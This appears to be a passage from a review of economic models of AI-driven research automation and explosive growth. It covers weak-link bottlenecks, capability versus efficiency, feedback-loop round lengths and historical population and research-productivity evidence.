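Automating all research raises the growth of income per person from 0.5% to 1.2% a year. This is a modest gain for such a large change, and it still depends on population growth. AI researchers cost money, so their number can grow only as fast as output, which still depends heavily on human workers. Most of the acceleration comes in the last few steps of automation before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where each additional automated task raises growth by more than the one before.

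The 46% figure depends on how economists measure technology. The calculation assumes that β = 3.1 describes technology that raises the output of labour and capital together. If β instead describes technology in labour-augmenting units, as Jones's 1.3% growth figure does, the calculation no longer requires dividing by the labour share, and companies would have to automate about two-thirds of goods production.

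### Earlier versions of the condition

Growth theorists had derived similar conditions before 2026. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argued that AI would allow labour to be accumulated, as capital is. In their model, output is A · K^b, where K is all machinery, including AI, and b is its weight in production. Growth explodes when r + b > 1.

If doubling all the machinery doubles output, b is 1. But with r at 0.32, any b above 0.68 is enough. The example above reaches the same threshold when automating 46% of labour tasks raises the weight on capital and AI from 0.40 to 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu used this threshold to show that their conclusion could hold even with some diminishing returns in production.

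Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, allowed for partial automation of both research and goods production. They wrote the condition as

Γ / ((1−Φ)(1−θ)) > 1

Here Γ is the automated share of research, 1−Φ is people's remaining weight in goods production, and 1−θ is β. If research is fully automated and β is 3.1, the weight on people has to fall below 1/3.1, or 0.32, which is the same threshold as before. Davidson and colleagues keep this structure and add separate terms for progress in software and chips.

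Korinek and Suh relied for the proof on *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models with advanced AI. The 2019 paper by Jones and two co-authors included a proof of a finite-time singularity, but it contained an error. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) credits Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof. Jones had long suspected that a simpler proof existed and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a proof that Jones calls elegant.

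Korinek and Suh also considered inputs that neither people nor machines can produce, such as minerals. When technology is constant and such an input has a weight of 10% in production, growth eventually stops, even though machines can take over more and more tasks. The result changes if technology improves. A 10% weight on minerals leaves up to 0.9 for everything else, and with r at 0.32, Erdil and Besiroglu's sum is 1.22, still above one. But this holds only if other inputs can replace minerals easily enough. Korinek and Suh expect fixed inputs to eventually limit the production of both goods and ideas, but they did not model this limit together with automated research.

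Growth could become very fast even without research. Erdil and Besiroglu considered an economy with constant technology in which AI can do every job, so that fY is one and growth is exponential. They defined explosive growth as 30% a year or more, whether or not the rate keeps rising, and calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be to reach it. They estimated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on chip prices and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. At that price, an economy that invested about a fifth of its output would grow 30% a year. They assumed that AI software can match the brain's efficiency. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, the economy would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast.

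## Theory: when some research tasks still need people

The condition for explosive growth in the previous section assumed an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of one, so enough AI labour could always make up for a shortage of people. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider the case where σ is below one. Any task that AI cannot do then becomes a weak link, an essential task whose slow improvement limits overall progress. If AI systems write code and analyse data in seconds but only people can judge which results to trust, a project advances only as fast as people can make those judgements.

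The argument extends an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services, where productivity grows slowly, take up more of it, so growth depends increasingly on the slow sectors. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines eventually do almost all the tasks, but their output becomes so cheap that people still earn about two-thirds of all income.

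Aghion and colleagues treat σ below one as the natural case. If σ were above one, research could do without people, and ordinary capital investment would lead to explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even without AI. The heavy investment of the twentieth century did not lead to explosive growth.

### A ceiling on research effort

Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks, and let w be the amount of work that goes into each one. Research effort R is then a kind of average of the work on all the tasks:

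R^((σ−1)/σ) = average of w^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and R is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values, as in the earlier example of drivers and vans.

Now let machines do a share f of the tasks, while L researchers divide themselves equally among the rest. Each human task receives L/(1−f) units of work. Suppose also that AI labour is unlimited. Because the exponent is negative when σ is below one, the automated tasks add nothing to the average, which leaves

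R^((σ−1)/σ) = (1−f) · (L/(1−f))^((σ−1)/σ)

Solving for R gives the most research that L people can achieve with unlimited help:

**R = L · (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))**

Without machines, the same people would produce research effort R = L. At σ = 0.5, automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies R by at most four. Each remaining task gets twice as many people, which doubles R, and only half as many tasks limit R, which doubles it again.

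| Tasks that machines do | Ceiling, σ close to 0 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Ceiling, σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × human-only research | 4 × | 32 × |
| 90% | 10 × | 100 × | 100,000 × |
| 99% | 100 × | 10,000 × | 10 billion × |

The ceiling is low when machines do half of the work and can be extremely high when they do nearly all of it. The calculation also assumes that researchers can move to whatever tasks remain. If they cannot, for example because a chemist whose work AI has taken over lacks the skills to work on a clinical trial, the multipliers at σ = 0.5 fall to 2, 10 and 100.

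Each multiplier is a one-time gain. If automation stops at 90%, research effort can rise at most 100-fold, and the growth rate eventually returns to what growth in the human workforce allows. With the economy-wide values used earlier (β = 3.1 and λ = 1), 100 times as much research eventually makes technology 4.4 times as advanced as it would otherwise be. A single step of automation raises the growth rate permanently only in Romer's case, where β is zero.

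### Research that already uses machines

Laboratories relied on machines long before AI, so part of the gain from automating research has already happened. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much remains for a laboratory with a fixed budget. His co-author Charles Jones built the growth models described in earlier sections. The remaining gain depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and σ.

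Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in US and OECD figures. In his main examples, Benjamin Jones assigns the other third to machines, assumes that they do half of the tasks, and sets σ at 0.5. These values imply that machines are four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they do, and that research already proceeds 1.78 times as fast as it would without them. With half of the tasks automated, research can proceed at most 4 times as fast as it would without machines, so even infinitely productive machines could speed it up only by a further factor of 4/1.78, or 2.25.

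| Change | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the machine tasks, while equipment such as microscopes does the rest as before | 1.44 × |
| All machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks | 2.25 × |
| Machines also take over 25% of the tasks that people do now | 4 × |
| Machines also take over 90% of the tasks that people do now | 225 × |

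Automating more tasks without improving the machines also achieves little. If machines took over every human task but kept their fourfold cost advantage, research would again speed up by a factor of only 2.25.

Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. In his example, machines must take over at least about half of researchers' current tasks to achieve this, however good the machines are. If they take over 60%, their productivity must rise about a hundredfold, and if they take over 80%, about tenfold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". On these figures, such a country would not speed up progress tenfold in a field where more than half of researchers' tasks cannot be done inside a computer.

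These results depend heavily on σ. Benjamin Jones's best direct evidence is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated σ at about 0.5 in the median of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But the study measured how the contributions of different people on a team combine, and work by people and work by machines may combine differently.

He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that speed. Similarly, Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War while economic growth has not accelerated. This is good evidence that weak links exist, but we can infer little from it about how strong they are. If calculation makes up 10% of research tasks, the ceiling is 1.2 times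 human-only research at σ = 0.5 and 1.7 times at σ = 0.8, and nobody could reliably tell the two apart in the historical record. At 90% automation, the ceilings are 100 and 100,000 times human-only research, respectively.

The share of tasks that AI can take over also varies by field. Benjamin Jones expects it to be highest in pure mathematics and software design, which consist almost entirely of thinking, and lower in drug development and particle physics, which need experiments. The share may not rise steadily, because new instruments can create new work for people. Computers transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, but Bronwyn Hall, an economist who discussed the paper, observes that people still do a large share of the important ones.

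Weak links may also appear when progress in separate fields combines into growth for the whole economy. Very fast progress in software would then add little to overall growth if energy, construction and medicine improved slowly. Benjamin Jones adds that an acceleration far short of tenfold would still matter. Over 150 years, productivity grows about 15-fold at 1.8% a year and 47-fold at 2.6%.

Even AI that could do every research task would leave some weak links in place. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly and is limited by the laws of thermodynamics. They also separate two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that people must learn more and more to reach the frontier of a field, which may not hold back an AI system that can absorb far more knowledge than a person. The other is that researchers find the easiest ideas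 first. AI might be better at finding ideas, they write, but it wouldn't change which ideas there are to find.

### When machines keep taking over tasks

The ceiling stays fixed only if the automated share does. Suppose instead that machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining human tasks every year. The ceiling then rises at the rate q/(1−σ), and Aghion and colleagues show that this adds to growth in the same way as a growing workforce:

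g = λ · (n + q/(1−σ)) / β

If the workforce is constant (n = 0), with σ = 0.5, β = 3.1 and λ = 1, and machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, technology grows by 1.3% a year, the US rate used in earlier sections. Over a century, the share of tasks that need people falls to 13% of its starting level, and research effort rises 57-fold with no increase in the number of researchers.

This works only if AI labour grows fast enough, which in the example means more than 4% a year. Otherwise, machines will become the scarce input. If the number of machines grew only as fast as output, as in the 2019 model, that would be too slow at this value of β. Better software and chips can increase AI labour much faster than that.

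Past growth seems to have depended on this kind of expansion, since Jones and Tonetti find that most of that growth came from using fast-improving machines for more tasks. But a constant q gives only steady growth. For growth to accelerate, progress in AI must speed up automation.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out how fast automation must spread, as AI labour grows, for the feedback to keep its strength. When AI labour, M, rises relative to human labour, L, the automated tasks become less of a constraint, so each further 1% of AI labour adds less to research effort. Automating more tasks offsets this by giving the extra AI labour new tasks. The two effects cancel when the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks, (1−f)/f, falls by (1−σ)% for each 1% rise in M/L. If the ratio falls at least that fast, growth that was accelerating can keep accelerating.

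At σ = 0.5, the ratio must fall by about half a percent for every 1% rise in AI labour relative to human labour. For an economy where machines start with half of the research tasks, this means the following:

| AI labour relative to human labour | Largest share of tasks that may still need people |
|---|---|
| Starting level | 50% |
| 100 times as much | 9% |
| 10,000 times as much | 1% |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 0.1% |

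The condition must eventually fail if there is any task that AI can never do. If 1% of research tasks always need people, research effort can never exceed 10,000 times the human-only level at σ = 0.5. The effect of this limit on technology depends on β. Ten thousand times as much research eventually multiplies technology by about 20 if β is 3.1 and by 100 million if β is 0.5. With the lower value, technology could still improve enormously before a permanent human bottleneck slowed growth.

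### Capability and efficiency

The standard idea production function adds up all research work, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The function also implies that enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a much stronger one.

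Tadepalli avoids this by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. A million copies of an AI system that cannot do a task contribute nothing to it. Tadepalli's model holds computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, so AI labour grows only when software becomes more efficient.

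The next table shows research effort as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve alone, when σ is 0.5. AI labour is measured in human-researcher equivalents.

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

If efficiency improves while capability stays at 50%, research effort quickly approaches its ceiling of 4, and extra AI labour then adds almost nothing. If capability improves while AI labour stays at 10 times human labour, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and research effort cannot exceed 11, the combined labour of the people and the machines.

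To find the long-run condition for acceleration, Tadepalli lets both kinds of progress depend on the general level of AI technology, A. Each 1% rise in A makes AI labour η% more plentiful and cuts the share of tasks that need people by μ%. AI labour then grows in proportion to A^η, and the human ceiling in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research effort eventually follows whichever grows more slowly. With computing power and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas:

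- **Efficiency:** λη > β
- **Capability:** λμ/(1−σ) > β

If A measures efficiency itself, then η = 1 and the efficiency condition becomes λ > β, or r > 1. This is the same threshold as under full automation, but here the capability condition must also hold.

Suppose that λ and η are 1 and that β and σ are 0.5, so that r is 2. Under full automation, the growth rate would rise in proportion to A^0.5. Under partial automation, the capability condition requires μ to exceed 0.25 for growth to accelerate. At μ = 0.2, research effort eventually rises only with A^0.4, too slowly to offset β, and growth fades. At μ = 0.3, research effort rises with A^0.6 and growth still accelerates, but only in proportion to A^0.1. The feedback regains its full strength at μ = 0.5, the rate of automation that Davidson and colleagues require. Slower automation weakens the acceleration, but stops it only if μ is 0.25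 or less.

Tadepalli's calibration, which a later section covers, suggests that AI's efficiency is more likely than its capability to be the constraint. A fixed stock of chips supports only a limited amount of AI labour, so in this model better efficiency increases the supply of research labour, as population growth does in the older models.

The separation only partly answers the objection about weak researchers. Within a single task, Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so many mediocre attempts at choosing a research direction can replace one brilliant choice. Tadepalli considers this more plausible for a task than for research as a whole. The assumption also means that AI with better judgement than any person counts only as more efficient, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman skill at choosing what to study. The model doesn't describe full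 automation either, because the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

A larger omission is that chips in the model only run AI researchers. Real AI companies also need them to train new models and, as the previous section noted, to run experiments, which could be a weak link even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held. Estimates of how far computing power can replace researchers, covered later, vary widely. The two conditions are therefore better read as necessary but not sufficient for an explosion driven by AI labour.

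### How partial automation could make research less productive

Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which AI harms research by weakening the incentive to do it, whereas in the cases above it at worst had no effect. In their model, each innovation requires one step that machines can do and another that needs people, and it makes the previous innovation obsolete. When machines speed up their step, new products replace old ones sooner, so a firm that pays people to finish an innovation has less time to profit from it. In the extreme case, where innovations follow one another instantly, firms earn nothing from human research and innovation dwindles. This effect depends on firms paying for research out of the profits it brings, so public funding could counteract it.

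Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, propose a different mechanism, based on how people use knowledge. AI condenses the stock of existing knowledge, and human researchers combine what is left into new ideas. Researchers are most productive with an intermediate amount of material, because too little gives them few ideas to combine and too much overwhelms them.

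Faster progress in AI makes researchers more productive when this condensed knowledge is very scarce or very abundant. Mi and colleagues call the range in between an "AI trap", where AI discards information that would have been useful later. Their example is the grooved surface that engineers designed for space shuttle runways, which road builders later adopted to reduce skidding. A specialised AI tool might have filtered out the runway research as irrelevant to roads.

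The trap lowers each researcher's productivity but not long-run growth. In the model, at every level of knowledge, growth is proportional to the speed of AI progress. If AI progress becomes 10% faster inside the trap, growth also becomes 10% faster, but this requires over 10% more researchers, which leaves fewer people to produce other goods.

Mi and colleagues derive these results from assumptions and do not test them against data. They assume that AI improves at a steady rate regardless of how much research people do, that these improvements always strengthen filtering, and that only people can create new ideas. The last assumption rules out AI systems that make discoveries, so the trap applies at most to a period in which AI prepares the material and people still create the ideas.

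## Theory: how long one round of the feedback loop takes

The growth equations in earlier sections assume that AI researchers become more productive the moment software improves. In practice, improvements come in rounds. Researchers design a better model or chip, and a company must train or manufacture it, test it and deploy it before it can help with the next design. Ord calls the time one round of this feedback loop takes the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

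Many feedback loops have rounds too short to notice. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the noise builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, which listeners often cannot hear. A round of AI research can take months or years, which is long enough to change the path of growth.

### Generation time and doubling time

A loop can speed up because each round brings a larger gain or because each round takes less time. Doubling time, the more familiar measure, combines the two:

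doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth factor per round)

A loop that doubles AI's capability every six months has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every year. But suppose a round always takes a year, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and would approach zero if the pattern continued. Capability would still be finite after four years, because only four rounds fit into that time, and together they multiply it by 32,768.

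### When growth can reach infinity

Ord proves that when improvements come in rounds, the technology level A reaches infinity by a definite date if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to an infinite one.

1. Suppose the round lengths have no finite total. Then only a finite number of rounds can end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date.
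2. Suppose the gains have a finite total. Then A can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many rounds there are.
3. Suppose both conditions hold, and choose any level of A. Because the gains have no limit, some finite number of rounds takes A past that level, and those rounds end before the total time runs out. This is true of every level, so A passes all of them before a definite date.

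Even if each round is shorter than the last, the total time can be infinite. For example, the sum of rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any finite number. If rounds have a minimum length, even a few seconds, infinitely many of them would take forever, so a singularity is impossible.

Growth can still be superexponential. With instantaneous feedback, the earlier example dy/dt = y² reaches infinity at time 1. Suppose instead that y changes in rounds of length 0.1, and that its value at the start of each round sets the speed for the whole round. Then y is about 6 at time 1 and 16,000 at time 1.5, and by time 2 it has 104 digits.

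Superexponential growth without a singularity is a rare special case in the standard equations, but Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once each round of the feedback loop takes time. For example, AI capability could grow 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and this pattern could continue for ever without a singularity.

### Solomonoff's loop, with and without a minimum

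In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modelled a loop in which AI takes over the research that makes computers cheaper. In Ord's simplified example, AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The rounds add up to four years, at which point computer speed reaches infinity.

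Now suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The table shows computer speed as a multiple of its starting level.

| Year | No minimum | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | no value | 32 |
| 5 | no value | 512 |
| 6 | no value | 8,192 |

The two paths are identical until the rounds shorten to three months. After that, speed doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. This is ordinary exponential growth, at a much higher rate than at the start. A 1,000-fold improvement takes about five and a quarter years instead of four.

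In Solomonoff's original model, the feedback is continuous rather than in separate rounds. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every four years when only people do the research, and grows faster as AI researchers join them. It reaches infinity after about 4½, 11 or 21½ years, depending on how much people spend on AI. In the fastest case, one year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have. The other cases assume a tenth and a hundredth of that spending. Like Ord, Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but he thought a 100-fold expansion of the research community was very likely within the 11 years of the middle case.

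The rounds can take a finite total time even if speed doesn't double each round. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) considered computers that produce all new knowledge and get faster as knowledge accumulates. Knowledge grows exponentially if their speed is proportional to knowledge, but reaches a singularity if their speed is proportional to the square of knowledge.

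The same contrast appears when we count rounds of the loop. Suppose the first round takes two years. If speed is proportional to the round number, the next three rounds take 1 year, 8 months and 6 months. The first 1,000 rounds then take about 15 years, and the total grows without limit as more rounds are added. If speed is proportional to the square of the round number, infinitely many rounds take only about 3.3 years in total.

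### How long rounds take in practice

The length of a round depends on what AI is improving:

| What AI improves | Typical length of a round |
|---|---|
| The method of printing circuits on chips | Decades |
| Chip manufacturing and data centres | Years |
| The training of new AI models | Months |
| The tools and instructions around a model | Seconds |

Ord gives the longest and shortest figures. He estimates decades for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest circuits, and seconds for an AI system to redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

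Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more, while hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the Oxford research institute Forethought, also puts the longest delays in chip production, because companies have to build new factories.

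The shortest loop does not determine how fast the others run. Ord expects an AI system that keeps redesigning its scaffold to run out of improvements quickly unless the model inside it also changes. Training a new model is also only part of a round. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that new frontier models came one to two years apart, while training took about three months.

Future rounds could be shorter or longer. 80,000 Hours points out that a round of the loop through factories and robots can't be shorter than the time it takes to build a whole production chain, including solar panels, chip factories and robots. Nobody knows how short that time could become. Fruit flies build a brain and a body in about a week, so fast replication is possible in nature, but this is little evidence of how soon industry could approach that speed. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving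 AI, lists the rising cost of checking new systems among the things that could slow later rounds, so a large gain in one round does not necessarily make the next one shorter.

### Making training faster

Chan and colleagues think model training is the most important slow step in software research. When a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model, a company can train a more capable model in the same time. It can instead train an equally capable model in half the time, provided the smaller job still keeps all its chips busy.

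Ord discusses work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on AI systems that use this second option repeatedly. If every generation shortened training time by enough, infinitely many rounds would take a finite amount of time, and growth would reach a singularity. Eth and Davidson do not suggest that the improvements could continue for ever, and Ord expects training time to reach some minimum.

Before it does, training may slow the loop only a little. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, starts from an estimate that, under full automation, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To halve the length of the whole round, training time must halve too, which takes a sixth doubling of efficiency, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

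For example, a round might consist of nine months of software research followed by three months of training. After six doublings, research takes four and a half months and training takes one and a half, so the round has halved to six months. If training could not get faster, the round would take seven and a half months at that point, and it could never take less than three.

Forethought also simulated full automation arriving suddenly, while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months software efficiency takes to reach infinity in the model.

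| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In this simulation, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. The effect is larger than 20% because the simulation begins with software improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, but with training runs that companies have not yet shortened. If automation came gradually, they would have time to shorten them along the way. Retraining therefore delays an explosion more when AI takes over the research suddenly.

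The simulation leaves out two things that would shift its dates in opposite directions. It lets training become faster without limit, whereas Ord expects a minimum training time. It also leaves out improvements that do not require a new AI model, such as better tools or further training of an existing model. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving the same model as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but they think it is unclear how far this could go.

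### Whether a minimum round length matters

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and AI improves exponentially at a much faster pace.
4. AI approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

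The ceiling might come from the physical limits of silicon chips, from the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power, or from a lack of training data. It could be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

Steady growth in the third phase depends on the assumption that each round improves AI by the same percentage. In the idea production function with AI researchers, this happens only when r = 1. If r is above 1, the percentage gain per round keeps increasing, so growth keeps accelerating even though the rounds cannot get any shorter.

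In the earlier example with full automation and r = 2, software efficiency doubles in the first 12 months and reaches infinity after 41 months if feedback is instantaneous. Suppose instead that AI researchers can use their improvements only at the end of each round. The table shows software efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

| Months | Instantaneous feedback | Three-month rounds | One-year rounds |
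|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 36 | 68 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 48 | no value | 775 | 24 |
| 60 | no value | over 10¹⁵ | 140 |

A 1,000-fold improvement takes 40 months with instantaneous feedback, 48 months with three-month rounds and 66 months with one-year rounds. The minimum round length removes the singularity and can delay progress by months or years, but it does not prevent very large gains. With three-month rounds, software would almost certainly reach some other limit before month 60.

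Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a model in which each improvement raises research productivity only after a delay. The delay limits how fast improvements can amplify one another but does not affect whether they do. If each improvement leads to one twice as large, improvements can double in size at most once per delay, however much computing power a company adds.

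Burtsev ran scenarios with the same half-year delay but different strengths of feedback. He measured the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, to a much more capable superintelligence. The transition took 72 years without feedback, about 12 years with fairly weak feedback and less than half a year with the strongest. In the last case the transition is shorter than the delay, so only feedback from systems that came before AGI speeds it up. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths and both thresholds for illustration, so the scenarios are not forecasts.

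Whether a process has a singularity also has little bearing on how large its gains are over any realistic period. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, successive rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. This process never reaches a singularity, but if A starts at 1, A has 620 digits after four rounds, at about time 2. In the second, rounds shorten very slightly faster, and successive rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A. This process reaches a singularity at about time 101, but after a million rounds, at about time 13, A has gained only 14.

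Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a similar gap in equations without rounds. If x starts at 1 and grows as dx/dt = x^1.01, it becomes infinite at time 100. With an exponent of 1, x would grow exponentially and reach about 10⁴³ by then.

For the same reason, Ord does not find it reassuring that a singularity is hard to reach. If AI sped up research by a constant factor of ten, the growth curve would keep its shape, but a decade of progress would happen every year.

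## History: population, researchers and growth

If the theory is right, growth should accelerate for as long as extra output leads to extra researchers, then stop accelerating. Human history includes both situations. For most of it, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive, but since the late nineteenth century people in richer societies have had fewer children.

### A million years of population growth

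In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) tested the theory on estimates of world population going back to one million BC. The model assumes that every person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people find ideas twice as fast. It also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that technology limits population. When farming improves, the population grows until income per person falls back to its old level.

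Together, these assumptions create a feedback loop in which more people find more ideas, the ideas increase food production, and the extra food supports more people. In Kremer's simplest version, where λ is one and β is zero, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size.

| Date | World population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
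| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across the 37 periods in the full data, population growth was on average about 0.5 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gave longer periods more weight. Wars and epidemics interrupted the pattern. World population stagnated during the Mongol invasions, for example, and fell during the Black Death.

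This correlation does not prove that population drove technology, since anything that kept speeding up invention would also have made population growth accelerate. Kremer considered whether technological growth sped up by itself, regardless of population size. For that to fit the ancient data, each doubling of technology would have had to make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that much.

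### Landmasses cut off from each other

Kremer tested whether larger populations find more ideas by comparing regions that lost contact around 10,000 BC, when the ice age ended and rising seas flooded the land bridges between them. Comparing modern countries cannot settle the question, because ideas cross borders. If the isolated regions started with similar technology and population density, those with more land had more people and should have advanced faster. The table shows how the regions compared around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage restored contact.

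| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the regions by technology in the same order as by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while people in mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

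If technology were unrelated to initial population, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120. These odds are evidence against pure chance, but they don't distinguish the effect of population from the effects of other advantages of a large landmass, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate.

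Kremer's model fits the order of the gaps better than their sizes. When Kremer set it to match the population density of Europe, Asia and Africa, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure. This setting also required people to be about six times as inventive as the world population data suggest. Kremer thought poor data and differences in land quality might explain part of the mismatch, but accepted that the simple equations might also be wrong.

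### How rising incomes broke the loop

Kremer's fuller model predicts that the loop will eventually break. Population takes time to respond to better technology, and families can grow only so fast. As a larger population finds ideas more quickly, technology begins to grow faster than population, and income per person rises. Above some level of income, parents choose to have fewer children. Economists have suggested several reasons, including that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on childcare, and that parents invest more in each child's education.

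This change, which Davidson dates to about 1880, is called the demographic transition. Before then, labour, capital and technology all increased when output did, so growth could accelerate. Afterwards, more output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that this slowdown in acceleration is unsurprising under models in which ideas get harder to find, because steady growth in those models requires an exponentially growing population.

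The timing supports the theory only modestly. Kremer knew that fertility had fallen in rich countries and built this into his model, so it was not an independent prediction. World population growth kept accelerating until the 1960s, decades after growth in the leading economies had become steady. This could be because much of the added population lived in countries that did little research.

### Researchers and productivity since 1950

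For the twentieth century, economists can count researchers directly instead of using population as a proxy. In *Time Series Tests of Growth Models*, Jones (1995) compared the number of scientists and engineers in research and development with total factor productivity growth. The United States had fewer than 200,000 of these researchers in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan had about 120,000 in 1965 and over 400,000 in 1987. The numbers also rose strongly in France and Germany.

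If β were zero and λ were one, as in Romer's model, productivity growth should have risen in proportion to the number of researchers. Instead, it had no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan. The mismatch remains if the four countries are treated as a single economy, because research expanded in all of them.

The test is strong evidence against a simple link between the number of researchers and the growth rate, but it does not show why the link fails. Ideas may be getting harder to find, which is the semi-endogenous explanation, or researchers may be spreading across more products, or duplicating so much of each other's work that λ is close to zero. Later researchers have used longer-run statistical relationships to choose between these explanations. Herzer, who set out to avoid the limitations of earlier tests, found strong evidence for semi-endogenous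 growth.

Jones also tested whether investment in physical capital could raise growth permanently. When a country raised investment by one percentage point of output and kept it there, growth was faster for no more than about eight years. In the simplest estimate, output per person rose by about 1% in total. This agrees with the theory that accumulating ordinary machines raises the level of income but cannot sustain growth by itself.

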